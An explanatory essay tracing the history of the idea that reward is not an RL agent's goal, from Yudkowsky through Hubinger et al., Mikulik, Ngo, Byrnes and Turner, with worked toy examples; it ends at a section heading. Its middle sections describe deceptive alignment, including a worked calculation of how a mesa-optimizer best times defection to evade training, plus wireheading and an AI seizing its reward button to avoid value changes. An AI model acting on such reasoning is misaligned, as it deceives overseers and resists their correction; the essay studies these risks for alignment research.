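# Was "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" a New Idea or Inner Alignment Restated?

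## What reward does in reinforcement learning, and the four claims in dispute

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a rule scores the result, and a training procedure changes the system to make high-scoring actions more frequent. Researchers have trained programs this way to play backgammon and Go, and AI companies now use the method on the language models behind chat assistants.

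The *policy* maps each situation to an action. In modern systems it is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. The *reward function* assigns a number to what the policy does during training, and the *training algorithm* uses that number to adjust the weights. People sometimes use "agent" for the policy alone and sometimes for the policy and the algorithm together, which has confused the discussion.

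Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, write that the agent's "sole objective is to maximize the total reward". This can easily be read as predicting that a system trained hard enough on reward will want reward, perhaps badly enough to seize control of whatever provides it. In July 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner disputed that prediction in an online essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Some researchers replied that they had already made the point in a 2019 paper on how a trained system's goal can differ from its training objective. Whether they had depends on what the point was, which in turn depends on what happens to the reward number after the reward function produces it.

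In their textbook, Sutton and Barto explain that "reinforcement learning" refers to a problem, a class of methods for solving it, and the field that studies both, and they warn that confusing the problem with the methods leads to trouble. The problem is to maximize reward, and the methods differ a good deal in how they use the reward.

### Agents that compute reward and maximize it

Some methods, of which value iteration is the simplest, put reward inside the agent's own decision procedure. Suppose three rooms, A, B and C, are in a row, and an exit beyond C gives a reward of 1. The algorithm keeps a table of how much reward the agent can still collect from each room, multiplying future reward by 0.9 for each step of delay. All entries start at 0. On the first sweep through the table, C's entry becomes 1 because the exit is next door. B's becomes 0.9 on the second sweep and A's becomes 0.81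 on the third. A fourth sweep changes nothing, so the table has converged. In any room, the agent now adds each move's immediate reward to the discounted value of the next room and takes the move with the highest total, so it goes to the exit because it has calculated that doing so leads to reward.

The extreme case is AIXI, a mathematical idealization of a perfectly intelligent agent. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) gave an early statement of the model, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) states it in a single line. In each cycle, AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a reward. To choose an action, it considers every computer program that could be generating its experience and discards those that contradict what has happened so far. It weights each remaining program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits,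 so simpler programs count for more. AIXI then considers all its possible future actions to the end of its life, adds up the rewards r_k + … + r_m that the remaining programs predict (k being the present cycle and m the last), takes the weighted average over programs, and chooses the action that begins the best plan. The sum of future rewards is therefore an explicit part of AIXI's rule for choosing actions.

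No computer can run AIXI exactly. Hutter calls it "limit-computable", meaning that a computation can converge on the right action but can never confirm that it has reached it. Still, a scaled-down approximation learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. AIXI is also optimal only on average. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), other agents may beat it in a particular environment, but none can earn a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity.

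*Wireheading* is when an agent seizes or alters the source of its reward signal. Hutter listed the question of whether AIXI would do this under "drugs" and answered "likely no", since an addict dies and collects little reward in the long run. That reason depends on the drug being fatal, so it wouldn't apply to a machine that could safely rewire its signal. Hutter did expect AIXI to manipulate or threaten a teacher for more reward. Everitt and Hutter (2018) were less reassuring in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, where they wrote that a very capable system that optimizes a reward signal may find a way to short-circuit it. Turner thinks AIXI would kill its makers and wirehead forever, unless they gave it something like a constant reward. The three answers differ about what maximizing reward would involve, but all of them correctly assume that AIXI maximizes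 it, because Hutter defined AIXI that way.

### Reward as a multiplier

Policy gradient methods put reward somewhere else. The family includes PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common choice for large neural networks, and REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. In its plainest form REINFORCE changes the weights after each action by this rule:

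change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The gradient is the direction in which to push the weights so that the same action becomes more probable in the same situation. The learning rate, usually a small constant, sets the general size of the steps, and the reward scales the individual step. With a reward of 0 nothing happens. A negative reward pushes the weights the other way. (Williams also allowed a baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward first. Hence the "offset" in the full name, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility".)

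Williams proved that these steps, on average, move in a direction that increases expected reward. In the simplest case, expected reward is the sum over actions of p(a) × r(a), the probability of each action times its reward, and its gradient is the sum of r(a) × ∇p(a). Since ∇p(a) equals p(a) × ∇log p(a), that sum is the average of r(a) × ∇log p(a) over actions sampled from the policy, which is what the rule produces on average. The learner never computes its expected reward or the gradient, which is why Williams calls the algorithms "simple".

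The policy takes no part in the calculation. It receives a situation and outputs an action, and the training algorithm then uses the reward to update the policy's weights. After training, the engineers can delete the reward function without changing how the policy behaves.

### Red doors

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an imagined agent that learns to find the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. What will it do when the doors are blue and some other things are red? A version with two weights is small enough to work out by hand.

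The agent faces two objects and picks one. It gives each object the score w_door × door + w_red × red, where "door" is 1 for a door and 0 for anything else, and "red" is 1 for a red thing and 0 otherwise. It then chooses at random using a softmax, so an object's probability is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over both objects. In training, the exit is always a red door and the alternative is always a grey crate. The reward is 1 for picking the exit and 0 for picking the crate. The weights (w_door, w_red) start at (0, 1), so the untrained agent favors red things and ignores whether an object is a door.

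The red door scores 1 and the crate 0, so the agent picks the door with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73. Suppose it picks the door and gets a reward of 1. Here, the gradient of the log-probability is one minus the probability, times the door's features, or 0.27 × (1, 1). With a learning rate of 1, the weights move to about (0.27, 1.27), and the agent now picks the door 82% of the time. Another rewarded step raises this to 87%. (Williams's formula for a logistic unit, learning rate × r × (y − p) × x, gives the same numbers, because a softmax over two options is a logistic unit.) When the agent picks the crate, the reward is 0 and the weights don't change.

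Every update adds the same amount to both weights, because the two features always occur together in training. The gap between them therefore stays at 1 throughout training. After a million trials the agent finds the exit almost every time. But if it is then offered a blue door and a red crate, the red crate scores higher by 1, and the agent picks it 73% of the time, as it would have before training. If doors are still what is rewarded, its reward drops from nearly 100% of the maximum to 27%.

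If the weights start at (1, 0) instead, the same training yields an agent that picks the blue door 73% of the time. If they start at (0, 0), the agent chooses between the doors at random. All three agents had the same reward function and ended up near-perfect on the training task. They choose differently because their weights started at different values, and training on that reward did not remove the difference.

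The reward function still matters. If training includes the blue door and the red crate, and the weights again start at (0, 1), the agent will eventually try the blue door. If that is its first rewarded choice, one update moves the weights to about (0.73, 0.27), and the agent then chooses the blue door 61% of the time. Reward shapes the policy only through situations in which the policy acted, and it leaves alone any distinction those situations don't test.

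In the same position, having seen only red doors, AIXI would also consider both "doors give reward" and "red things give reward" possible, and it might well reach for the red crate on the first test. But AIXI perceives reward. One crate that gives no reward rules out every program in which red objects always give reward, and AIXI starts to favour the door without retraining. The softmax agent with frozen weights keeps choosing the crate 73% of the time, whether or not the crate gives reward, because its input doesn't include reward.

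### Outer alignment, inner alignment and reward optimizers

The usual vocabulary for such mismatches comes from the same 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. The *base objective* is whatever the training process selects for, which in reinforcement learning is generally expected reward. If training produces a network that itself searches among options according to some internal goal, the network is a *mesa-optimizer* and its goal is the *mesa-objective*. *Outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match what the designers intended, and *inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

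Sutton and Barto's chess example shows an outer failure, in which a program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when that loses the game. The red-door agent suggests an inner failure, since the reward was for doors and the agent goes for red. It is strictly a borderline case, because Hubinger and colleagues reserve "mesa-objective" for systems that search explicitly, and the agent's two-weight scoring rule barely qualifies. For systems in general, they use "behavioral objective", the goal that an observer with perfect inference would identify from the system's behaviour.

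Turner uses a narrower term, *reward optimizer*, for an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without the task done to the task done without reward. In his example, such an agent would rather have the reward and no pizza than the pizza and no reward. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward. Applying it requires finding or building a situation where the agent must choose between the reward and the task. Suppose the door agent can choose between a lever that gives a reward of 1 and leads nowhere, and a red door that no longer gives any. The lever is neither red nor a door, and with its weights after one step, the agent takes the door 82% of the time. AIXI would pull the lever once it had learned what the lever does.

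Specification gaming and wireheading are both distinct from wanting reward. *Specification gaming* means satisfying the literal wording of a task in an unintended way, for instance by writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. An agent may do that because it wants reward, or because training reinforced the trick without the agent having any view about reward. Wireheading is also weaker evidence of wanting reward than it seems. Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes, remarks that an AI might take control of its reward button only to stop further training from changing its values.

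### Four claims

Turner's title covers at least four assertions, and people have argued for and against "it" while holding different ones in mind.

The *definitional claim* is that it is not true by definition that an agent trained by reinforcement learning pursues reward. The red-door agent is a counterexample, and one is enough to establish the claim. Resistance to it comes from two uses of "agent". Williams proved that the agent climbs expected reward if the word includes the training algorithm, but this does not establish what the policy alone pursues. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the target states that a system steers towards from the metrics of its success. It adds that a system with a training cut-off stops learning at deployment and only chooses actions from then on, whereas a creature that never stops learning, such as a human being, does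 both at once, which makes it more tempting to conflate them.

The *type claim* is stronger. It holds that a reward function is a schedule of updates and does not state a goal at all, not even one the agent might miss. The toy example helps show how far this claim goes. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, and adding a constant to every outcome leaves the ranking unchanged. If the rewards were 2 for the exit and 1 for the crate, instead of 1 and 0, a planner that maximizes reward in the one-choice task would behave exactly as before. But a REINFORCE agent that happens to pick the crate would now have that choice reinforced, and its weights would fall from (0, 1) to about (−0.73, 0.27). In each update, the reward changes the agent's weights without measuring how good the crate is. Averaged over the agent's choices, though, the two reward schemes give identical updates, about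 0.20 on each weight per trial. On average, then, reward does behave like an objective, but it is the algorithm's objective. Someone who holds the type claim can accept that and answer that the designer should think about the individual updates. Someone who rejects it can say that the average is what matters over a long training run. Everitt and Hutter in effect reject it when they model the agent's utility as the discounted sum of its rewards.

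Neither of these claims predicts what actual systems will pursue. The *empirical claim* is that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not in fact pursue mainly the reward signal. The door example cannot establish this, as a small change to it shows. Suppose a lamp is fixed to whichever object will give reward, and the policy has a third weight, for the lamp, that starts at 0. The first rewarded step raises that weight by 0.27 along with the others, and from then on the agent favors lamps exactly as much as doors. If the lamp's weight starts at 3 instead, then after any amount of training the agent picks a lit crate over an unlit blue door 95% of the time. That agent is close to Turner's reward optimizer, and ordinary policy gradient training did not remove its preference for the lamp. Whether real training resembles the first version or the second depends on what a network already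 responds to when the rewards begin.

Whether reward is the target also depends on the algorithm. In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which do not plan with a learned model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on LessWrong, Gwern had objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. This dispute stems from a disagreement about where capable systems are heading. Everitt and Hutter concede that practical agents are rarely ideal reasoners, but argue that any intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to the ideal, so AIXI may be a fair guide to the long run. Turner knows of no real training process that has AIXI as its limit.

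The last claim is the *optimistic inference*, that a gap between reward and learned goals can help alignment as well as harm it. The vocabulary of inner alignment discourages this view because it describes the gap as something to eliminate. But suppose the designers wanted doors and mistakenly wrote a reward function that rewards red things. Training on red doors from starting weights of (1, 0) produces an agent that picks the blue door 73% of the time at test. The agent has missed the base objective, but that objective was wrong, so the designers get roughly what they wanted. From starting weights of (0, 1), they get the red crate. The arithmetic doesn't favour either outcome, so an optimist has to argue that real training produces the lucky one more often, or that engineers can learn to steer training towards it.

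The four claims are logically separate. One can accept the definitional claim and still expect training to produce reward optimizers, for the reason the lamp illustrates. One can also accept the definitional, type and empirical claims and regard the result as a catastrophe, because a system with an unknown goal may be worse than one with a known bad goal. Whether Turner's essay was new therefore has to be answered separately for each claim. A precedent for the definitional claim would be an earlier author who wrote that a trained agent need not pursue its reward. A precedent for the type claim would be someone who denied that reward is a goal in the first place, which is different from calling it a "base objective" that the trained system may fail to adopt. A precedent for the empirical claim would be a forecast about which goals training tends to produce, and a precedent for the optimistic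 inference would be an author who saw the gap between reward and learned goals as an opportunity. Two people who disagree about whether "reward is not the optimization target" was a new idea can both be right if one means the definitional claim and the other means the optimistic inference.

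## 2007 to early 2022: earlier texts that separated reward from the agent's goal

The oldest text in this line is *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, a short essay about evolution that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, published in November 2007. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many surviving descendants, and it gave them a strong taste for sugar and fat, which were scarce. People still have that taste now that sugar and fat are plentiful. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would have little reason to eat a cookie in a rich country today, but people eat cookies because they like them. Yudkowsky described organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximizing fitness, a phrase he took from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides.

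If natural selection stands for the training algorithm and fitness for the base objective, this is the definitional claim in a general form. A process that selects for one thing has produced creatures that want other things. Hubinger and colleagues later used the same example, and warned that the analogy would not survive "intense scrutiny". One weakness is that animals also learn within their lifetimes from pleasure and pain, and those signals resemble reward in reinforcement learning much more than fitness does. Rats that can stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains do so compulsively, though they are indifferent to how many descendants they leave. So people's lack of interest in fitness is weak evidence about whether an agent trained on reward would be interested in reward.

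Writers on AI risk did not immediately apply Yudkowsky's lesson to reinforcement learning. Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that reinforcement learning could only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that such agents would often work against people. He proposed agents that maximize a utility function they are initially uncertain about. Dewey therefore separated reward from utility, but as the goals of two different designs. He assumed that an agent built on reward wants reward. That assumption holds for the AIXI-like agents he had in mind, but the definitional claim contradicts it for trained agents in general.

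In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed training agents on a learned model of human preferences, and called the gap between reward and the agent's goal the "reward-result gap". Hubinger and colleagues explain this as the difference between the reward model used in training and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out from behaviour which rewards would explain it. Anyone who thinks this gap can be more than zero accepts the definitional claim. But the term still describes the agent's goal as a reward function, though a different one from the one the designers wrote.

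### Drexler's signals that guide training

Eric Drexler came closer to the type claim in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report on how advanced AI might develop. Section 18 is titled "Reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents". Drexler observes that in current practice, a reinforcement learning system provides rewards and is distinct from the agents it produces. In systems that train agents on many tasks, he writes, rewards are "not … sources of value to agents" but "signals that guide training".

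In that sentence, Drexler makes the definitional claim and much of the type claim, since he describes reward by its effect on training and denies that the agent values it. He doesn't deny that a reward function states somebody's goal, such as the developer's. He also limits himself to "current practice" and allows that reward-seeking agents can sometimes serve as models of self-modifying, utility-maximizing ones, so he makes no forecast about what more capable systems will want.

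Drexler also looked at rewards this way because he pictured developers trying out many algorithms, keeping some and discarding others, with developers, training systems and agents each having their own purposes. In this picture, the rewards in any one run are one adjustable part of a longer process. It matters less whether a reward function would be safe for an agent to maximize, because developers will look at the resulting agent and change the rewards if they dislike it. This works only if they can see what is wrong with the agent, an assumption that the next text put in doubt.

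### Base and mesa-objectives

Hubinger and colleagues published their paper in June 2019. They thanked Drexler for feedback and described his separation of learning from functionality as consistent with their own analysis. They also wanted to replace the older term "optimization daemons", which came from discussions of humans and evolution.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) distinguishes between a system's "purpose", which is what it is optimized to do, and its "goal", which is what it optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap has a purpose but no goal, because a designer searched for a shape that keeps water in a bottle, while the cap itself searches for nothing. Most of the paper concerns mesa-optimizers, trained networks that do search, which it expects mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

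They give a toy model of when training would produce such a network. Suppose that the environment comes in N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and that training can apply P bits of optimization altogether, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of the budget. Training has to spread the remainder over all N situations, whereas the network can apply its x bits to whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets

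(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and training favours the x that makes this largest. To take an arbitrary example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 situations the best x is 5, so the network gets about 998 bits of tuning per situation and does almost no searching. With 100 situations the best split is 75 bits of tuning and 50 of search, and with 200 the search takes up the whole budget. The authors admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. It does show why they thought that goals would matter more as AI systems took on more varied work.

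For a network that does search, they write the relation between its goal and its training as one maximization inside another:

θ\* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The network chooses the policy that does best on the mesa-objective encoded in its weights, and training chooses the weights whose policy does best on the base objective. Training scores only the policy, so it can't distinguish between mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour. If every door in the training mazes is red, for example, it can't distinguish "reach a door" from "reach something red". *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a system *robustly aligned* if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective everywhere, and *pseudo-aligned* if they agree only on the training data. A pseudo-aligned system is dangerous because it can stay competent in new surroundings.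 An agent that had learned to seek red things could navigate an unfamiliar maze well and reach the wrong object.

Reward is an "objective" throughout the paper, and in the maze example the authors label O_base as the reward function. They also state that an agent's actions no longer depend on the base objective once training is over. The paper therefore contains the definitional claim in full. It does not contain the type claim, at least in its wording. The reward function still expresses a goal, which belongs to the training process instead of the agent. (Whether this is a real disagreement or a choice of words was a large part of the quarrel in 2022.)

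The double maximization also makes training sound as though it compared all possible networks and kept the best one, which policy gradient methods don't do. *Risks from Learned Optimization* acknowledges that nearly all training in use is local search, which can reach a network only through steps that mostly improve performance. It also notes that an update after an agent misbehaves might improve its planning until it no longer makes detectable mistakes, without changing its goal. Turner later wanted people to think about reward this way, by looking at what a particular update does to a particular network.

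### Ways to be pseudo-aligned

The paper names three kinds of pseudo-alignment, and a cleaning robot illustrates two of them.

In *proxy alignment*, the system pursues something that correlated with the base objective during training. One robot might value the act of sweeping a dusty floor. The paper calls it "side-effect aligned", because pursuing its own goal happens to clean the floor. It cleans well until someone gives it a way to scatter the dust again, and then it sweeps the same floor forever. Another robot might value having dust in its vacuum cleaner. The paper calls it "instrumentally aligned", because it cleans the floor as a means to its own goal. It cleans well until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

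*Approximate alignment* means that the network has learned roughly the right objective but can't represent it exactly. *Suboptimality alignment* means that a system with the wrong objective behaves well because of a mistake. For example, a robot that wants to minimize the amount of stuff in existence might clean well because it wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up ceases to exist. Improving its understanding of physics would make it a worse cleaner.

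*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives several reasons to expect pseudo-alignment to be common. Training data seldom contain enough information to single out one objective, and most objectives that fit the data will differ from the base objective elsewhere. Even data that do contain the information may not help. In one example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent gets a reward when the lamp lights. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but training can't separate an agent that likes pressing buttons from one that likes lamplight, because the two behave identically.

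Proxies also take less computation to pursue. A person who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers their chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a person who dislikes pain just avoids it. Local search may also favour proxies because an agent that pursues a proxy needs to model how its actions affect the proxy, while an agent that pursues the base objective may also need to model how the proxy affects that objective. Training tends to build parts that work alone before parts that depend on them. "Risks from Learned Optimization" therefore suggests that mesa-optimizers might start out proxy-aligned and perhaps become more robustly aligned later.

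This is a forecast about which goals training tends to produce, so the paper is arguably a precedent for Turner's empirical claim as well. But the forecast is slightly different. Hubinger and colleagues compare the base objective with other features of the task, such as doors with red things. In the lamp example, the candidate goals are pressing the button and lighting the lamp. The paper doesn't discuss a third candidate, the number that the training algorithm receives when the lamp lights, which is the subject of Turner's claim. One could agree with everything the paper says about proxies and have no view on whether a capable system would come to want that number.

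The paper also contains a limited version of the optimistic inference. It suggests that if the base objective is an imperfect measure of what people want, it may be better for training not to produce an optimizer at all. A system that isn't optimizing for anything won't push a flawed objective to extremes, so it may be safe to train it on one. This reasoning covers only systems without goals of their own. Where a system does have a goal, the paper treats any mismatch with the reward function as a safety problem.

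### Deceptive alignment

In the most influential part of the paper, Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *deceptively aligned* when it has learned enough about the base objective to optimize for it as a means to some other goal. They propose three necessary conditions for deceptive alignment.

- The system's goal must extend across parameter updates, so that it cares about what happens after training has changed its weights. Otherwise, it has no stake in the matter and pursues its goal at once.
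- It must be able to model the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and have some idea what that objective is. Otherwise, it has no reason to give up anything now.
- It must expect the threat of modification to go away, because training will end or because it can escape. Otherwise, it gains nothing by waiting.

In a small example, a robot starts in the bottom left corner of a 3×3 grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible, but the robot wants to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many episodes as it can. There are five episodes, and training can modify the robot only after each of the first two. The robot knows all of this. If it goes to B in the first episode, an update replaces its goal with A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, training leaves its goal unchanged, and it reaches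 B in the remaining three. The robot therefore reaches B most often if it pursues the base objective perfectly until the updates stop.

Hiding the end of training from a system like this robot would not remove its incentive to defect. Suppose the robot doesn't know which episode it is in and goes to B with probability p each time. It reaches B exactly once if it goes there during training, and 3p times on average if it gets through both training episodes without doing so. Its expected number of visits is then 5p − 7p² + 3p³, which is highest when p is 5/9, or about 0.56. At that probability it reaches B about 1.13 times on average, compared with once if it always chooses B. (The paper puts the best p at about 0.61, so it may use somewhat different rules.)

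A system can therefore get high reward in training while having a goal that has nothing to do with reward. The paper also describes how that goal could become fixed. Training still exerts some pressure on the goal while the system tries to serve both it and the training objective, or misjudges when it is safe to defect. If the system stops acting on its own goal altogether until training is over, the goal no longer affects its behaviour, so training puts little pressure on it to change. The paper says that the objective may then "crystallize".

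The paper gives arguments on both sides about how likely such deception is. Because the system has to watch for chances to defect while doing its work, deception takes extra computation, and a penalty on computing time would discourage it. But a deceptive system can look up the base objective in its surroundings instead of storing a full description of it in its weights, so a preference for simple networks would favour it. Deception is also more likely if the system works out the training objective before training has changed its own objective, which may happen because gradient descent reacts only a little to each mistake. The analysis is speculative, as the paper says, and no experiment in the paper tests it.

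"Risks from Learned Optimization" is closer to Turner's view on proxies than on the long run. The paper considers it plausible that, with enough training in sufficiently varied environments, the system will eventually represent the base objective fully. The system might then adopt that objective as its own goal, have a goal that points to whatever it has learned the base objective to be, or keep some other goal and serve the base objective for strategic reasons. In a reinforcement learner, the base objective is expected reward, so the first two outcomes come close to an agent that does pursue reward. A defender of the empirical claim can accept that agents pursue proxies early in training and still doubt that they do so at the end.

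### *Utility ≠ Reward*

In September 2019, three months after *Risks from Learned Optimization* came out, its co-author Vladimir Mikulik restated the paper's central worry for a wider audience in *Utility ≠ Reward*. The essay began as a talk at a summer school on AI alignment, and Mikulik credits its core ideas equally to Skalse, van Merwijk, Hubinger and himself. He applies the idea directly to reinforcement learning and makes it the main point, writing that it is not in general true that "the policy of an RL agent is optimising ...". He uses evolution as an example. People are optimized for replication but aren't optimizing for it, since otherwise far more of them would donate sperm and eggs.

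That sentence already makes the definitional claim, so the claim was not new in 2022. Mikulik specifies that by "agent" he means the policy, the part that makes decisions, which avoids an ambiguity that has caused much of the confusion. He also argues for the claim explicitly, whereas the paper leaves the argument mostly implicit. His premise, which holds for REINFORCE, is that the policy chooses each action without using the reward signal. He concludes that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, because "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". At best, the policy has some internal objective that accurately represents the reward, and the two can differ.

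The conclusion is right, but the argument is weaker than it looks. People often pursue things they have no access to. A grandparent may save money for a child who will be born after the grandparent's death. This requires only an idea of the thing and a disposition to act on it, and nothing in the training procedure prevents a policy from representing reward. Mikulik partly concedes this when he allows for an internal representation that matches the reward. So the argument shows that the reward signal does not itself steer a policy's choices. It leaves open whether reward is the policy's goal, which depends on what training has put inside it.

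The premise has exceptions, as Mikulik signals with "standardly, at least", because some networks receive their reward as an input. For example, RL², a method of training a recurrent network to learn new tasks quickly, gives the network the reward from its previous step along with its other observations. Hubinger and colleagues mention RL² as one of the closest existing things to a mesa-optimizer, so the exception is relevant here.

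Mikulik expects an agent's goal to differ from its reward by default, because many objectives fit the same training behaviour and because proxies are easier to pursue than the objective they stand in for. The paper gives the same reasons at greater length. Like the paper, he compares the learned goal with the intended task without asking about the reward signal in particular. He uses "utility" as a metaphor and doesn't suggest that anyone must model these agents as maximizing expected utility. He also reads "optimiser" in "mesa-optimiser" loosely, as "goal-directed", whereas the paper requires explicit search.

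The title of Mikulik's "Utility ≠ Reward" caused some confusion, because "utility maximizer" and "reward maximizer" were already names for two kinds of agent, much as in Dewey's paper. When a reader raised this, Mikulik replied that he had only wanted friendlier words than "mesa-objective" and "base objective". A reader who took the title in the older sense could agree that utility differs from reward and still believe that a reinforcement learner wants reward.

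Mikulik presents outer and inner alignment as two steps, then adds a point missing from the paper, that alignment need not be divided this way. Perhaps a designer could arrange training to produce a friendly goal without a friendly reward function for it to match. He calls this *end-to-end alignment*. It would align the AI directly to its human operator and treat everything else in training, including rewards, as "merely levers that influence the outcome".

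The designer in the previous section wants an agent that seeks doors but has written a reward function for red things. In the two-step scheme, the designer must first correct the reward function, whereas in the end-to-end scheme, the designer may leave it alone and choose starting weights that still lead to the right agent. A designer who does this no longer treats reward as a statement of the goal, so the idea leads towards the type claim as well as the optimistic inference.

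Mikulik doesn't go that far. He says it is unclear how the approach would work in practice, and he gives no reason to think that mismatches between reward and goal will tend to be helpful. Nearly all of the essay is a warning. He argues that even if we proved a reward function safe to optimize, we would still need to work out how to give an agent that objective, and he says that we neither understand our AIs' objectives nor know how to set them. But the passage shows that by 2019 at least one of the paper's authors didn't regard closing the gap between reward and goal as the only possible aim.

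### Ngo and Byrnes

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, developed the idea of levers further in *AGI Safety from First Principles*, a series of essays from September 2020. He argued that an objective function affects an agent's motivations only through the samples of behaviour that it scores during training. Rewards for things the agent never does have no effect on it, however carefully chosen. The red-door agent, for example, is unaffected by the reward for blue doors until it tries one. Ngo concluded that designers should judge an objective function by the motivations it helps to produce, together with the rest of the training setup, and worry less about whether it would be safe for an agent to maximize.

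This is most of the type claim two years before Turner's essay, although Ngo kept the word "objective". It also gives the type claim a practical meaning. If two designers wrote the same reward function but trained their agents in different situations, Ngo would expect the agents to have different motivations. Someone who thinks the reward function specifies a goal would say that both designers specified the same goal and at least one agent failed to learn it. Both descriptions fit the facts, but only Ngo's draws attention to the choice of training situations.

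Steven Byrnes reached a similar view by thinking about brains. In July 2021 he published *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, which linked to Mikulik's essay. Byrnes was writing about agents that plan with a model of the world, a type that Turner's argument would later exclude. In the agents he describes, a learned *value function* scores each plan the agent considers, and the reward signal corrects the value function afterward. The agent wants whatever its value function currently rates highly, which may be a cake, a friend's approval, or reward itself if the agent has an idea of reward and has come to value it. Byrnes complained that even experts "sometimes sloppily talk as if" such agents plan to maximize future reward.

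Value iteration's finished table gives exactly the discounted reward, so saying that the agent maximizes value is equivalent to saying that it maximizes reward. But a learner in a large world visits few of its possible situations, so its value function is partly a guess, and the agent acts on that guess. A person can know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and have no desire to take it. Hubinger and colleagues had considered a related design, a system with a built-in planner and a model trained to predict reward. They thought this would avoid some kinds of pseudo-alignment but would still leave the learned model underdetermined outside the training data.

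Byrnes makes the definitional claim in his post and extends it to planning agents, for which Mikulik's argument about access is least convincing. He was more guarded about the empirical claim. His account allows an agent to learn to value reward, and whether it does depends on which of its ideas get the credit when a reward arrives. This differs from the question about doors and red things because the agent's own reward signal is now one of the things it might come to value.

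### How far the idea had spread

The distinction spread quickly among people who worked on alignment. The *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of research, linked to *Utility ≠ Reward* the month it appeared. In LessWrong's review of its best posts from 2019, a reader nominated the essay, called its title "probably the most important core point" of the mesa-optimizer paper, and said Mikulik's explanation was better than the paper's. The distinction reached a much larger audience in April 2022, when Scott Alexander explained deceptively aligned mesa-optimizers on Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many readers outside the field.

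Alexander's choice of subject suggests that people had heard the part of the idea about systems that hide their real goals until it is safe to reveal them. That story requires the trained system's goal to differ from its reward, but a reader can follow it without asking what reward does to a network's weights, and may come away thinking that reward is the goal the system should have had.

Turner was among the early readers. In October 2019, in a review of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, he linked to Mikulik's essay and noted with approval that Russell covers "the utility-reward gap". In a September 2021 interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, he criticized an approach for ignoring inner alignment and called objective maximization "an unnatural or improper frame" for getting good behaviour out of a transformative AI. His reason at the time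 came from his own work on why optimal policies tend to seek power. He thought the danger lay in an agent surveying all the outcomes it could bring about and picking the best by some rule. That worry is about agents that do maximize an objective, not about whether reward gives an agent an objective in the first place. By his own account, Turner wrote a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning while still believing that agents optimize reward.

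Turner's case shows that someone could know the vocabulary, link to the right essay and still not draw the conclusion. It is also why he later asked for an earlier author who had explained clearly enough for a reader to learn from them how reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. He could recall only one example, a comment that Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, had written "a few years back". He gave no link or date.

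## July 2022: what the essay claimed and how it argued

Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. He thanked Quintin Pope, who had challenged his assumptions about alignment in many conversations, and said he wasn't sure who had come up with the idea. He quoted Sutton and Barto's definition of reinforcement learning as learning to "maximize a numerical reward signal". He thought many people, including Sutton and Barto, seemed to expect very capable trained policies to be reward optimizers.

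He disagreed in two numbered statements. The first, the empirical claim, is that deep reinforcement learning agents (those whose policy is a neural network) "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". The second, the type claim, is that reward is not a kind of utility function. He relied on the definitional claim throughout but did not number it, an omission he acknowledged in December 2025, writing as TurnTrout.

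The wording of both statements varies in strength. The section heading above the pizza example says only that reward "probably won't be" the agent's primary target, while the first statement says "will not". Byrnes, who broadly agreed with the essay, commented that he would have written that such agents won't necessarily try to maximize reward. The second statement ends differently in two places. On the forum, it still said in August 2026 that reward is "not an optimization target at all", while the copy on Turner's own website says that reward "does not automatically describe the values of the trained AI". Anyone who accepts the definitional claim can accept the website's version, but the forum's version goes well beyond that claim.

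### Pizza and credit assignment

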